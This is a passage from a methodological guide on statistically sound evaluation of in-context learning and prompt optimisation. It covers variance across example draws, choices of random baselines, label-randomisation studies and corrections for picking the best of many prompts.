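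| Open-RS2 | 84.1 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 5.7 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| FastCuRL | 87.9 ± 1.2 | 78.8 ± 4.1 | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 87.8 ± 1.0 | 76.2 ± 4.6 | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before further training | 64.3 ± 0.5 | 56.2 ± 5.7 | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 79.4 ± 0.3 | 66.2 ± 3.6 | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 |

The first three trained models started from R1-Distill-1.5B and used reinforcement learning. The reported gains for the Open-RS models were 10 to 15 points, but the re-test found no significant improvement. The paper credits only DeepScaleR in this group with robust gains across benchmarks. It judges that FastCuRL's gain did not carry over significantly to AIME'25. That seems a little harsh, since a lead of 4.7 points is over twice its standard error across ten runs.

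Reinforcement learning produced clearer gains for models without such earlier training. Oat-Zero gained 15 points on MATH500 but almost none on AIME'25. The gains from supervised fine-tuning on written solutions held up best. OpenThinker, a model trained this way, scored 30.5% on AIME'24 and 26.0% on AIME'25, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the model it started from.

The study re-tested one finished model per entry without repeating the training, so it can't show whether DeepScaleR's recipe would produce an equally good model a second time.

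Larger models also vary between runs. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ran several models 50 times each on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B ranged from 30% to 70%, and that of OpenAI's o3-mini from 70% to 100%. Two averages of five runs could differ by 5 to 10 points. This agrees with the standard deviation they report for the DeepSeek model, 5.8 points, which implies that 95% of such differences should be below about 7 points.

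The strongest models had nearly solved these sets by spring 2025. Abdin and colleagues list Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 92% on AIME 2024 and 86.7% on AIME 2025, and more capable models have come out since. The sets are therefore of little use for comparing today's leading models, but researchers still use them to compare training methods on small models.

*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) reports that a change to reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 13.3% to 20.0% on AIME'24, a gain of two problems out of 30, and from 55% to 65% on AMC'23, a gain of four out of 40. Neither gain would be convincing alone. But across three models and two training algorithms, the changed version never scored below its baseline on the AIME or AMC sets. That consistency is better evidence than any single gain, although the comparisons are not independent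 because they share the same problems.

### Adding the two kinds of error

Suppose researchers test a method on *n* items with each of *m* example draws and average the scores. Let *p* be the method's accuracy over unlimited items and draws, and *σ* the standard deviation between the true accuracies of different draws. The two sources of error are independent, so their variances add up:

SE² ≈ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *σ*²/*m*

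With 40 items and an accuracy near 50%, the first term alone gives a standard error of 7.9 points. If draws differ by 6 points, which is towards the high end of the recent measurements, a test with one draw has a total standard error of √(7.9² + 6²) = 9.9 points. Other combinations, in points:

| Draws | 40 items | 160 items | 400 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
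| 20 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 |

With 40 items, increasing the number of example draws from five to twenty hardly reduces the error. With only one draw, the error stays at 6 points or more no matter how many items are added.

The formula slightly understates the benefit of repetition, because averaging over runs also reduces the part of *p*(1 − *p*) that comes from answers changing between runs. R1-Distill-1.5B's results on AIME'24 give a rough idea of how large that part is. For an accuracy of 28.7% on 30 problems, the binomial standard error is 8.3 points, and the standard deviation between runs on the same problems was 4.8. Since 4.8² is about a third of 8.3², unlimited runs would remove about a third of the variance and leave a standard error of 6.7 points. Ten runs bring it down to 6.9. The remaining 6.7 points depend on which 30 problems the competition contained, and only more problems can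 reduce them.

The same unstable answers make draws look more different in accuracy than they are. If two prompts are equally accurate overall but disagree on 10% of items, chance alone produces a standard deviation between their scores of about 1 point on 500 items and 3.5 points on 40 items. The spread measured on a small benchmark is therefore not a direct estimate of *σ*.

### Dividing a fixed budget

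Researchers with limited computing time have to choose between more draws and more items per draw. Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021), in *FLEX*, worked out how to balance the two for a benchmark of few-shot text classification. Earlier work ranged from 5 draws with large test sets to 1,000 draws with much smaller ones.

They first measured how long training and testing took. With their own fine-tuned model, training on one draw took 95 to 98 seconds of GPU time, and testing on one item took less than a second. They then listed the combinations of draws and items that fitted each budget. For every combination, they simulated 1,000 experiments at each of several true accuracies from 30% to 95%, and recorded the width of the 95% intervals and how often the intervals contained the true accuracy.

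Coverage within one percentage point of 95% required more than 60 draws, whatever the budget. Above 60, each budget had a best balance between draws and test items, because too many draws left too few items for each. Raising the budget from 36 to 48 GPU-hours narrowed the interval by 13%, and the next 12 hours would have narrowed it by only another 9%. Bragg and colleagues chose 48 hours, with 90 draws and about 470 test items per draw.

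A formula gives a first approximation to the balance. If items are plentiful and each draw gets its own, the best number of items per draw is

*k* = ( √( *p*(1 − *p*) ) / *σ* ) × √( cost of a draw / cost of an item )

With *p* at 50%, *σ* at 6 points and a draw taking 100 times as much compute as an item, *k* is about 83. For in-context learning, a new draw takes almost no extra compute, so the best choice is a fresh draw for every item, as Brown and colleagues did with GPT-3. But no two items then share a prompt, so the results don't measure how much a bad draw lowers the score. The formula also doesn't apply when items are scarce. With only 40, researchers should run all of them with every draw.

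### Running the repetitions

What to repeat depends on the claim:

| Claim | Change between repetitions | Keep the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This prompt suits our product | Sampled answers | Examples, order and wording |
| Examples help this model with this task | Examples, order and a few formats | Model |
| This way of choosing examples beats random choice | Pool of candidate examples | Model, number of examples and format |
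| This training method beats another | Examples, training seed and sampled answers | Starting model and number of labels |

In every case the researchers also need enough test items to represent the questions they care about. The procedure is then:

1. Draw new examples for each repetition, keeping them separate from the test items. A method that selects its own examples needs a new pool each time, and the baseline takes a random set from the same pool.
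2. Give both methods the same draws and the same items. If each method's score varies by 6 points between draws and the draws are separate, the difference between them varies by 8.5. Sharing draws reduces this variation for the same reason that sharing items does. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues published their sets of examples so that others could do this.
3. Save the result for every item in every repetition, which allows other researchers to run paired tests later.
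4. Report the average, the standard deviation between draws, the number of draws and the worst result. The worst result tends to get worse as the number of draws grows, so it means little without that number. Reporting only the best run would overstate the method's accuracy.

The worst result matters because a user with five labelled examples gets one draw, not the average of twenty.

Suppose the group in the hypothetical experiment repeats the comparison with ten pools, including the original one, on the same 40 items. The new method's net gains are 5, −1, 3, 2, 6, 0, 4, −2, 3 and 1 items. The average is 2.1 items, or 5.3 points, and the standard deviation between pools is 6.5 points. Dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 2.1 points. Using the multiplier for ten repetitions (2.26 instead of 1.96), the 95% interval runs from about +1 to +10 points.

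That interval covers new pools but not new items. To include variation between items, the group averages each item's gain over the ten pools and takes the standard deviation of the 40 averages. If this is 0.30, dividing by √40 gives a standard error of 4.7 points. The combined standard error is √(2.1² + 4.7²) = 5.2 points. This slightly overstates the error because both parts include some of the same random variation. The interval now runs from about −5 to +15 points. The method probably helps on these 40 items, but the group can't yet claim that it helps on others. The original gain of five items was the second largest of the ten, and with two of the pools the new method did worse than random choice.

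## Choosing a random baseline that isolates the claimed cause

In the hypothetical experiment, the new method averaged 2.1 more correct answers out of 40 than randomly drawn examples did over ten pools. Even if a larger test confirmed that lead, it wouldn't show that the method's way of assembling examples caused it, because the method also had 100 validation labels and compared many candidate sets. The baseline had one random set per pool and no validation labels.

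A random baseline should substitute a random choice for only the part credited with the gain and keep everything else the same, including the model, items, number of examples, labels, number of model calls and tuning effort. If researchers rewrote their instructions six times for the new method, they should also try six versions for the baseline, or use the final wording for both.

Different claims call for different baselines:

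| Baseline | What stays the same | Explanation that a clear lead rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | Answer options | The score is luck |
| No examples | Model, instructions, scoring | The model could already do this well |
| Randomly drawn examples | Pool, number and format of examples | Any examples would have helped as much |
| Same examples, random labels | Example texts, format, label words | Correct labels added nothing |
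| Random prompt text | Place in the prompt, way of selecting it | The meaning of the wording added nothing |
| Random search | Labels, number of candidates, model calls | Trying many candidates and keeping the best was enough |

### Guessing, and leaving the examples out

On 40 items with two equally common answers, a guesser gets 27 or more right in about 2% of tests and 22 or more in about 32%. The new prompt's original score is therefore hard to explain as guessing, unless the group tried many prompts, since the best of many guessers scores higher than a single one. When the labels are unbalanced, always giving the more common answer is a harder baseline to beat than tossing a coin. If 25 of the 40 items were positive, always answering "positive" would get 25 right, three more than the group's baseline prompt.

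The score from random guessing also shows which tasks are worth using. If a model given good examples does no better than chance, corrupting the examples can't lower its score much, so the comparison will make the examples look unimportant.

The no-example prompt needs to be written as carefully as the prompt it is compared with. In Pushkin and colleagues' tests, adding one sentence made a 14-point difference.

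### What random labels reveal

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study to use random labels. It compared language models' scores when the prompt had 16 randomly drawn examples with correct labels, 16 with random labels, or no examples. The tests covered 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and six models with 774 million to 175 billion weights. These are reported as 12 models because each ran in two ways, predicting the label from the text or the text from the label. Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points for nearly all 12, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

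Other replacements lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences from another source reduced scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested. Replacing the label names with random English words reduced them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels directly. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing the model the kind of text, the possible labels and the format.

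Two replies showed that this conclusion was too general. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) pointed out that the averages hid large differences between tasks. On a hate-speech dataset, the accuracy of GPT-J, one of the six models, differed by as much as 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels. The paper proposed a measure of how much of the few-shot gain depends on correct labels:

share = ( score with correct labels − score with random labels ) / ( score with correct labels − score with no examples )

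Suppose a model answers 21 of 40 items correctly with no examples, 27 with correctly labelled examples and 25 with randomly labelled ones. The share of the gain that depends on correct labels is (27 − 25)/(27 − 21), or one third. One more correct answer with random labels would halve that share, so a reliable estimate needs far more than 40 items.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the test with Llama and Falcon models, averaging over 500 random sets of examples. They disregarded cases in which the model, even with correct labels, did no better than a guesser that knew how common each label was. In the remaining cases, random labels almost always reduced the probability that the model gave to the right answer. They suggest four reasons why the earlier study found so little effect:

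- It measured only final answers, which change less than the probabilities behind them.
- It used 16 examples, and the harm from random labels grows with more.
- Only one of its models had more than 20 billion weights, and larger models react more strongly.
- On some tasks its models may have been close to guessing.

Kossen and colleagues also had models identify which of two co-authors had written a private message. No model could have learned this in training, yet Llama 2 models did better than chance after seeing labelled messages. Labels can therefore teach a model something new, although they may add little on a task it has already learned.

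More recent models show both patterns. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight classification tasks. The model averaged 69.5% with no examples, 79.3% with eight correctly labelled ones and 52.8% with eight whose labels were systematically inverted. But on QQP, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, the scores were 40.6%, 78.4% and 71.6%, so about four fifths of the gain from correctly labelled examples remained when every label was wrong. These percentages exclude answers that the script couldn't match to a label, which made up as many as 13% of the no-example answers on one dataset.

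Inverted labels are not a random baseline. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) explains that researchers still want the true answer after randomising the labels, but test whether the model adopts the new rule after flipping them. With two classes, random labels are right about half the time and carry little information, while inverted labels consistently mislead. A drop in accuracy under inversion shows that labels influence the model but overstates how much correct labels add.

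In short prompts, random labels can also all turn out the same. With five examples and two possible labels, this happens in one draw out of 16. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested six models of up to 8 billion weights on prompts whose eight examples all had the same label. The models were right on at most 12% of items from the other class. A few such draws can pull down the average of a random-label baseline and make correct labels look more valuable than they are. Shuffling the existing labels among the examples avoids this because it keeps the count of each label the same. Researchers should average over many shuffles, since some leave most labels in the right place.

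*When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) tested shuffling on models that process audio. The models followed the required output format as well as before, but transcribed speech less accurately. The paper's explanation is that a transcript depends on its own recording, so a mismatched pair can teach only the format.

Removing the labels entirely is a harsher change than randomizing them because it also alters the format. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) tried this for detecting illegal advertising. A prompt with 32 unlabelled examples did worse than one with no examples, and it wrongly flagged 42% of harmless texts, compared with 8% when the examples had labels. In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of a random label is a random reward.

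Unrelated text can serve as a control for the claim that certain examples do harm. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced some of 32 labelled film reviews with edited reviews whose new labels were also correct, for instance by changing "I can say" to "I can't say". Accuracy fell, in some cases below the score with no examples. They also tested inserting neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", in place of the edited reviews, to separate the effect of those reviews from that of any disruption. They averaged each condition over 100 random selections.

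### Retrieved examples against random ones

Many selection methods retrieve the labelled examples that most resemble each test item. In *Comparative Analysis of Demonstration Selection Algorithms for LLM In-Context Learning*, Shu and Du (2024) compared six methods with random selection on five datasets, using Llama 3 8B and 4 to 20 examples. They concluded that some methods struggle to beat random selection.

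Retrieval did better in their detailed results than this conclusion suggests. The three retrieval methods beat random selection in 59 of 60 comparisons. All six methods together lost to random selection in 25 of 120 comparisons, and two entries, RD-direct and RD-channel, accounted for 21 of those losses. Both entries are based on the random-label paper by Min and colleagues, who drew their examples at random and didn't propose a selection method. The two entries also ran on different software from the random baseline.

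Shu and Du describe all their scores as accuracy, but the RD-direct scores may be macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight and is what Min and colleagues reported for classification. RD-direct scored 40.6 on MRPC, a two-label task, with both four and eight examples. A model that always gave the more common label on MRPC's validation set would have a macro-F1 of 40.6 and an accuracy of 68%. If the metrics do differ, those losses are not evidence about selection. In the cleanest comparison, between random selection and a similarity method from the same software package, the similarity method won all 20 times, by 1 to 26 points.

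Wu and colleagues compared random selection with retrieval by shared words and by similar meaning, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Retrieval also clearly outperformed random selection here, at almost every number of examples. In the two-class task, the lead was largest with eight examples or fewer and narrowed from about 32 examples onward. In a task with 13 classes, it stayed large throughout.

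The number of classes explains part of this. With eight random examples and 13 equally common classes, the prompt includes an example of the item's own class only 47% of the time, but with two classes it almost always does. A retriever tends to find examples of the right class, so it helps more when there are many classes. But 32 random examples would include the right class 92% of the time, and retrieval still did better, so coverage can't be the whole explanation.

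The pool from which examples are retrieved also matters. Wu and colleagues had thousands of labelled texts to retrieve from, and advertising spam often reuses wording. In another of their tests, they hid an exact copy of the test item, with its label, among up to 127 random examples, and Mistral's accuracy stayed nearly perfect. If the pool contains near-copies of test items, retrieval could succeed in much the same way. A simple check is to give each test item the label of the most similar text in the pool, without using a language model. Copying the answer from a similar example doesn't work for maths problems, because similar problems usually have different answers. This may be why *Don't Take Things Out of Context* found no dependable advantage from choosing similar examples on GSM8K.

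A larger pool also requires more labels. Wu and colleagues report that in-context learning with 200 examples nearly matched fine-tuning on 4,480, and they describe this as using 22 times fewer labels. But the retriever apparently chose a different 200 for each item from the same training set, so all 4,480 texts would have needed labels. The result may not hold for a pool of 100 cases, like the one in the hypothetical experiment, because it would contain far fewer close matches.

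### Random strings as prompts

To test whether the meaning of a prompt matters, researchers can replace its words with random ones. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Strings from the Library of Babel*, did this for the separator, the short text (often "Answer:") between a question and the model's answer. They generated 160 strings of random tokens, scored each on 64 labelled cases, and tested the best one. They compared it with OPRO, an optimiser that uses a language model to generate new separators based on earlier ones and their scores. OPRO also had 160 candidates, four in each of 40 rounds.

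Across nine classification tasks and eight models, the selected random strings came within 1% of OPRO. EvoPrompt, which combines and mutates prompts, was 3.4% ahead of them in a separate comparison. The averages for two of the older models show how much the choice of baseline matters:

| Separator | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One random string, no selection | 46.9 | 45.1 |
| "Answer:" | 50.5 | 50.3 |
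| Best of 160 random strings | 62.3 | 61.5 |
| OPRO | 62.0 | 63.9 |

On GPT-2 Large, OPRO gains 15 points over a single random string and 11.5 points over "Answer:", which nobody had tuned for these tasks. The gain disappears when random strings get the same number of tries and the same labels as OPRO. On GPT-2 XL, OPRO still leads this matched baseline by 2.4 points.

The result shows that a method which picks the best of 160 prompts needs a baseline that also picks the best of 160. It doesn't show that wording is irrelevant to long instructions or reasoning problems, because these models are old or small by current standards and the tasks involved short texts with fixed labels.

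### Random search with the same budget

Random strings are too crude a baseline for methods that write whole prompts. A better control keeps the language model that writes the candidates but removes the optimiser's special mechanism. *Simplicity Goes Far* uses such a control, in which a language model sees a few random examples and writes a prompt. The system scores each prompt on validation data and selects the best one. Only the current best prompts carry over from one attempt to the next.

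The first test removed reinforcement learning from StablePrompt, an optimiser that trains its prompt-writing model on the scores of earlier prompts. On one set of classification tasks, the version without reinforcement learning scored 0.4 points higher, and the 95% interval for StablePrompt's advantage was −2.3 to +2.0 points. StablePrompt led by 1.8 points on MMLU and by 4.4 points on tasks where a prompt must convey an instruction inferred from examples. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to help on some tasks.

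On the instruction tasks, StablePrompt's 4.4-point lead disappeared when the control ran for 100 passes through the data and StablePrompt ran for 30. Whether this comparison is fair depends on how the budget is measured. The control took longer than StablePrompt (14.7 hours against 6.7) but cost less ($5.90 against $9.98) because it could run on a cheaper processor. A paper should say whether it gave both methods the same number of labels, candidates or model calls, or the same amount of time or money.

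An unequal budget can also make the control look weaker than it is. The second test compared the control with GEPA, the optimiser in Lumer and colleagues' study. On HoVer, a fact-checking task, the control scored 45.7% with GPT-4.1-mini after 620 system runs and calls to the prompt writer, while GEPA scored 49.7% after 7,051. After 7,068, the control scored 54.7%. On HotpotQA, a question-answering task, a larger budget for the control reduced GEPA's lead from 6.0 points to 1.3. These are single runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

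The group in the hypothetical experiment can apply the same control. Suppose its method assembled 20 candidate sets from each pool and scored them on the 100 validation cases, which takes 2,000 model calls. A random search draws 20 sets at random from the same pool, scores them on the same cases and keeps the best. Invented averages over the ten pools might look like this:

| Prompt | Average right out of 40 |
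| --- | --- |
| Guessing | 20.0 |
| No examples | 21.0 |
| One random set | 21.8 |
| Best of 20 random sets | 23.5 |
| New method | 23.9 |

Using validation labels to choose among sets accounts for 1.7 items of the new method's 2.1-item lead over one random set, and the method's own way of assembling sets accounts for the other 0.4. The experiment is far too small to distinguish 0.4 items from zero. Someone who wants a good prompt still benefits from the full 2.1 items, but a paper about the new way of assembling sets can claim only the 0.4.

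### Prompt optimisers that don't beat the starting prompt

Some optimisers fail the easier test of beating the unoptimised prompt. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six optimisers three times on each of four tasks, using Anthropic's Claude Haiku. Each method tried about 100 candidate prompts on 20 training questions, and the researchers scored the result on 100 test questions. Of the 72 runs, 49% scored below the unoptimised prompt.

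The exception was HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers rated for quality, where all six methods gained on average, by up to 6.8 points. The paper's explanation is that optimisation helps when a task rewards an output format that the model can produce but doesn't use by default.

The coin-flip comparison hides this difference between tasks. If all 18 HelpSteer2 runs improved, then about 35 of the other 54 runs, or 65%, scored below the starting prompt. The runs are also not independent, because every run on a task is compared with the same starting score. If that score happened to be high, most of the task's 18 runs would look like failures.

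The success didn't carry over to a weaker model, Amazon's Nova Lite, where five of the six methods scored below the starting prompt on HelpSteer2. Over all four tasks, 14 of the 24 scores were below the starting prompt's, seven were above and three were equal. Other researchers have had better results with a different optimiser, GEPA. In *MAS-PromptBench*, it improved performance on all five tasks when a single model worked alone, though its effects ranged from large gains to severe losses when several models worked together.

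A gain over the starting prompt doesn't show what caused it. Six different methods all beat the starting prompt on HelpSteer2, so the cause may be something they share, such as trying many prompts and keeping a good one. To test this, Zhang and colleagues would have needed to compare the methods with a random search.

### Training an optimiser on wrong answers

Another way to test a claimed mechanism is to corrupt the information it supposedly relies on. Some optimisers use "textual gradients", where a language model compares an answer with the correct one, writes criticism, and uses it to revise the prompt. The name comes from ordinary training, where a gradient shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. If the analogy holds, wrong answers in the training data should make the prompt worse.

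In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators. They replaced the correct answers to the 30 training questions with wrong ones and found no significant loss of accuracy on any of the three tasks. They think the optimiser mostly learns the format and general strategies, such as reasoning step by step or avoiding the answer "unknown". Wrong answers needn't interfere with learning these, much as random labels can still show a model the format.

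Two other controls partly support this explanation. Leaving out the correct answers significantly lowered accuracy on the logic puzzles but not on the other two tasks. Asking the model to improve the prompt without any training questions beat the original prompt on science and arithmetic. However, textual gradients did better than this second control on arithmetic and the logic puzzles, so the training questions helped somewhat.

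Finding no significant loss is weak evidence that wrong answers do no harm. Melcer and colleagues ran 30 trials per condition in the setting where the optimiser adopted each new prompt without checking it. This gave a power of 0.79 to detect a large effect (0.8 standard deviations between trials). For an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, the power would be a little over one in three. They ran only five trials in the setting where the optimiser checked candidates on validation data, and the power was 0.12 even for the large effect. An exploratory test found that wrong validation answers reduced performance on arithmetic. The experiment makes a large effect unlikely in the first setting but leaves the question mostly open in the second.

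### Measuring the gain when nothing has improved

Even with a random baseline, a test can show a gain by accident. Researchers can measure how large such gains are by running the whole comparison with no real improvement in it. Unlike a formula, this *measured null* includes the effects of faults in the software and scoring as well as ordinary chance.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked claims that language models can improve by training on their own answers. They trained Qwen3-8B in several ways and put an untrained copy through the same tests as a baseline. Between two evaluations on 200 maths problems, with one answer per problem, the untrained copy seemed to have learned to solve six problems and forgotten how to solve nine. The answers should have been identical, because the software was set to always pick the most probable token. Much of the variation came from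 processing many requests together, which slightly changes the calculations. Sending requests one at a time reduced the number of changed results from 16 to 4.

A popular measure of new ability had a similar fault. It counts a problem as newly reachable if the original model fails every attempt (here 128) and the trained model succeeds at least once in the same number. By this measure, the untrained copy gained 7 of the 25 problems it had previously failed, because 128 failures don't show that a problem is impossible. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 128 attempts 53% of the time and succeed at least once in the next 128 attempts 47% of the time.

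All seven false gains rested on a single success, so requiring two successes removed every false gain in that comparison. But the study contained 11 separate evaluations of the untrained model, which make 110 ordered pairs. Across these pairs, the stricter rule still produced false gains on 5.8% of the problems, and on 13.6% in the worst pair. One of the trained models scored 4.8% under this rule, which does not look like real progress against the pooled null of 5.8%, although it did against a null measured only once.

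Xu and colleagues then compared the results on each problem with all 1,408 attempts by the untrained model. This comparison produced no false gains on held-out evaluations. Training on a stronger model's solutions improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved, while training on the model's own answers improved results on at most two. The larger baseline required no additional testing, because every training run already began with a fresh test of the same untrained model.

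The group in the hypothetical experiment already has the data for a measured null, since it scored one random set from each of ten pools on the same 40 items. Suppose those sets got 22, 19, 24, 21, 25, 20, 23, 22, 18 and 24 items right. Of the 45 possible pairs, eight differ by five items or more. If the group had picked two sets at random and called one of them the new method, that set would have led by at least five items about 9% of the time. This figure is rough because the pairs share sets, but it shows that the original five-item lead is not very unusual for two sets chosen in the same way.

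This null applies to single random sets, but the new method chose the best of 20. A null for the method's lead over a random search must therefore come from comparing two random searches, each choosing the best of its own 20 sets using the same validation cases.

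## Correcting for the best of many attempts

Suppose the group in the hypothetical experiment wrote 20 versions of its new prompt, scored them all on the 40 test items and reported only the best, which got 27 right. Each score depends partly on how good the version is and partly on luck with these items. Picking the highest score favours lucky versions, so the reported score is, on average, higher than that version's true accuracy, even if all 20 versions are equally good. This bias is called the selection effect, or the winner's curse.

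Picking the best of many attempts inflates the winner's score on the validation set used to pick it, but not its score on a held-out test set.

### How much of the winner's lead is luck

If several prompts have the same true accuracy and their errors are independent, the best score exceeds that accuracy by an average of

excess = *κ* × SE

SE is the standard error of a single score. The multiplier *κ* grows slowly with the number of prompts, from 0.56 for two to 1.16 for five, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With 40 items and an accuracy near 50%, SE is 7.9 points, so the best of 20 equally good prompts scores about 15 points too high.

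Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, estimate that part with a formula that breeders use to predict how much of a selected animal's advantage its offspring will inherit:

real share = *s*² / ( *s*² + *e*² )

Here *s* is the standard deviation between the candidates' true accuracies, and *e* is the standard error of the part of each score that the candidates don't share. Suppose *s* is 3 points and any two of the group's 20 versions disagree on 27.5% of items. On 40 items, *e* is then 5.9 points and the real share is 21%. The best version leads the average one by 12.3 points, of which about 2.6 are real. On 400 items it leads by 6.6 points, but 4.8 of them are real, so choosing on the larger benchmark gives a better prompt.

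Hu and Tang also measured the bias in automatic searches. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept the best version if it beat the current one on a fixed set of items. When that set had 16 items, the final instruction after up to 20 rounds scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on 600 held-out items, depending on the model and task. With 256 items in the set, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

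The validation scores of GEPA, the optimiser in Lumer and colleagues' study, had the same bias. With 16 validation items, the gain in classifying bank customers' queries was 18.8 points on the validation set but only 1.2 on held-out data. For sorting questions by type, the validation gain was 38.8 points and the held-out gain 19.2. GEPA's developers reported results on separate test sets, so this finding doesn't undermine their published gains.

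### The best of twenty guessers

The usual guessing baseline for two equally common answers is 50%, which is what one random guesser scores on average. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) argues that researchers who report the best score from *t* prompts should compare it with the best score from *t* random guessers.

The number of items that one guesser gets right follows a binomial distribution. With *n* items and a probability *p* of guessing each correctly, the chance of exactly *k* right answers is

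*f*(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) *pᵏ* (1 − *p*)*ⁿ⁻ᵏ*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Let *F*(*k*) be the chance of *k* or fewer right answers, which is the sum of these terms from 0 to *k*. The best of *t* independent guessers gets *k* or fewer right only if all of them do, and the chance of that is *F*(*k*)*ᵗ*. The chance that the best gets exactly *k* right is therefore

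*F*(*k*)*ᵗ* − *F*(*k* − 1)*ᵗ*

Multiplying each *k* by its chance, adding up the results and dividing by *n* gives the *maximum random baseline*:

expected best score = (1/*n*) Σ *k* ( *F*(*k*)*ᵗ* − *F*(*k* − 1)*ᵗ* )

The same reasoning shows how surprising a particular score is. The chance that the best of *t* guessers gets at least *k* right is 1 − *F*(*k* − 1)*ᵗ*. On 40 items, one guesser gets 26 or fewer right with probability 0.981 and therefore reaches 27 about 2% of the time. The best of 20 reaches 27 with probability 1 − 0.981²⁰, or about 32%. Some other values:

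| Guessers | Average best score, 40 items | Chance that the best gets 27 of 40 | Average best score, 400 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0% | 2% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 59.2% | 9% | 52.9% |
| 20 | 64.7% | 32% | 54.7% |
| 100 | 69.6% | 86% | 56.3% |

The group's 67.5% is 17.5 points above the usual random baseline but less than 3 points above the baseline for the best of 20 attempts. On 400 items, the same percentage would be far above the best score expected from 100 random guessers.

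To see how often the choice of baseline matters, Yauney and Mimno tested six models on 16 multiple-choice tasks with 32 to 200 items each. For each model, task and number of examples in the prompt (one, two or four), they tried up to 200 sets of examples and kept the best score. Of the 288 best scores, 255 beat the usual baseline, but only 199 beat the maximum random baseline. The other 56, or 22% of the 255, beat only the usual baseline.

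Five of the tasks accounted for 51 of those 56 cases. The correction mattered where the models were barely better than guessing, which wasn't simply on the smallest tasks. All six models clearly beat both baselines on the task with only 32 items.

Yauney and Mimno used small models from 2023 and 2024, such as Llama 2 7B, and compressed them to make the test harder. When they re-analyzed other groups' published results, only 3% to 10% of apparent wins vanished. Those studies had tried just ten prompts per task or used a larger model and 1,000 items.

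The maximum random baseline can also help researchers decide whether a prompt is worth running on held-out items. Yauney and Mimno split each task 100 times, chose the best prompt on three quarters of the items, and predicted whether it would beat guessing on the rest. Predictions based on the maximum random baseline were right 79% of the time, compared with 82% for the usual baseline. But fewer of them were false positives, because using the usual baseline meant predicting success in nearly every case.

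The baseline treats prompts as independent guessers, which is only an approximation. A model tends to get the same items right under different prompts, so its scores usually vary less than those of independent guessers, which makes the baseline too strict. At the extreme, 20 prompts that always produce the same answers amount to one attempt. The baseline can also be too lenient, for example when one label is more common than the others and the model always gives it.

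Beating the average score of the best guessers is also weak evidence. With 20 guessers and 40 items, the best guesser beats that average in more than half of tests, so the probability in the third column of the table is more informative. Even a prompt that clearly beats every guesser may be no better than the prompt the group started with.

### Comparing the winner with the starting prompt

A test of whether the best candidate really beats the starting prompt has to allow for both the number of candidates and the similarity of their answers. The economist Halbert White published such a test in 2000, the Reality Check. For prompts it works like this:

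1. Score the starting prompt and all the candidates on the same items, and calculate each candidate's gain.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the items, as large as the benchmark, and recalculate every candidate's gain on it.
3. Subtract each candidate's original gain from its recalculated one. The remainders vary around zero, as they would if no candidate were better than the starting prompt.
4. Record the largest remainder.
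5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times.

The average of the recorded values is the best gain expected from chance alone. The *p*-value is the share of recorded values at least as large as the best gain in the original scores. Because every candidate is recalculated on the same sample, candidates that behave alike also vary alike, and the test doesn't count them as separate attempts.

Suppose the 20 versions in the hypothetical experiment disagree with each other on 27.5% of items, as often as they disagree with the baseline. If none of them is better than the baseline, the best will still lead it by about 11 points on average. In nearly half of such tests, the best version would lead by at least 12.5 points, the gain that the group reported. Treating the 20 gains as independent would put the expected lead at 15.5 points, which is too high because all the gains are measured against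 the same baseline score. The bootstrap is unreliable with 40 items, so the test's *p*-value is only a rough guide.

According to *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019), the Reality Check shows whether the apparent winner beats the benchmark but doesn't identify every candidate that does. Because the test uses the largest gain in points, a single very noisy candidate can also raise the threshold for all the others. *4Cast Lab* (2026), a paper on forecasting software, explains that a later version, Hansen's test of superior predictive ability, divides each gain by its standard error before taking the largest.

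### A gain of 1.9 points when chance would give 2.7

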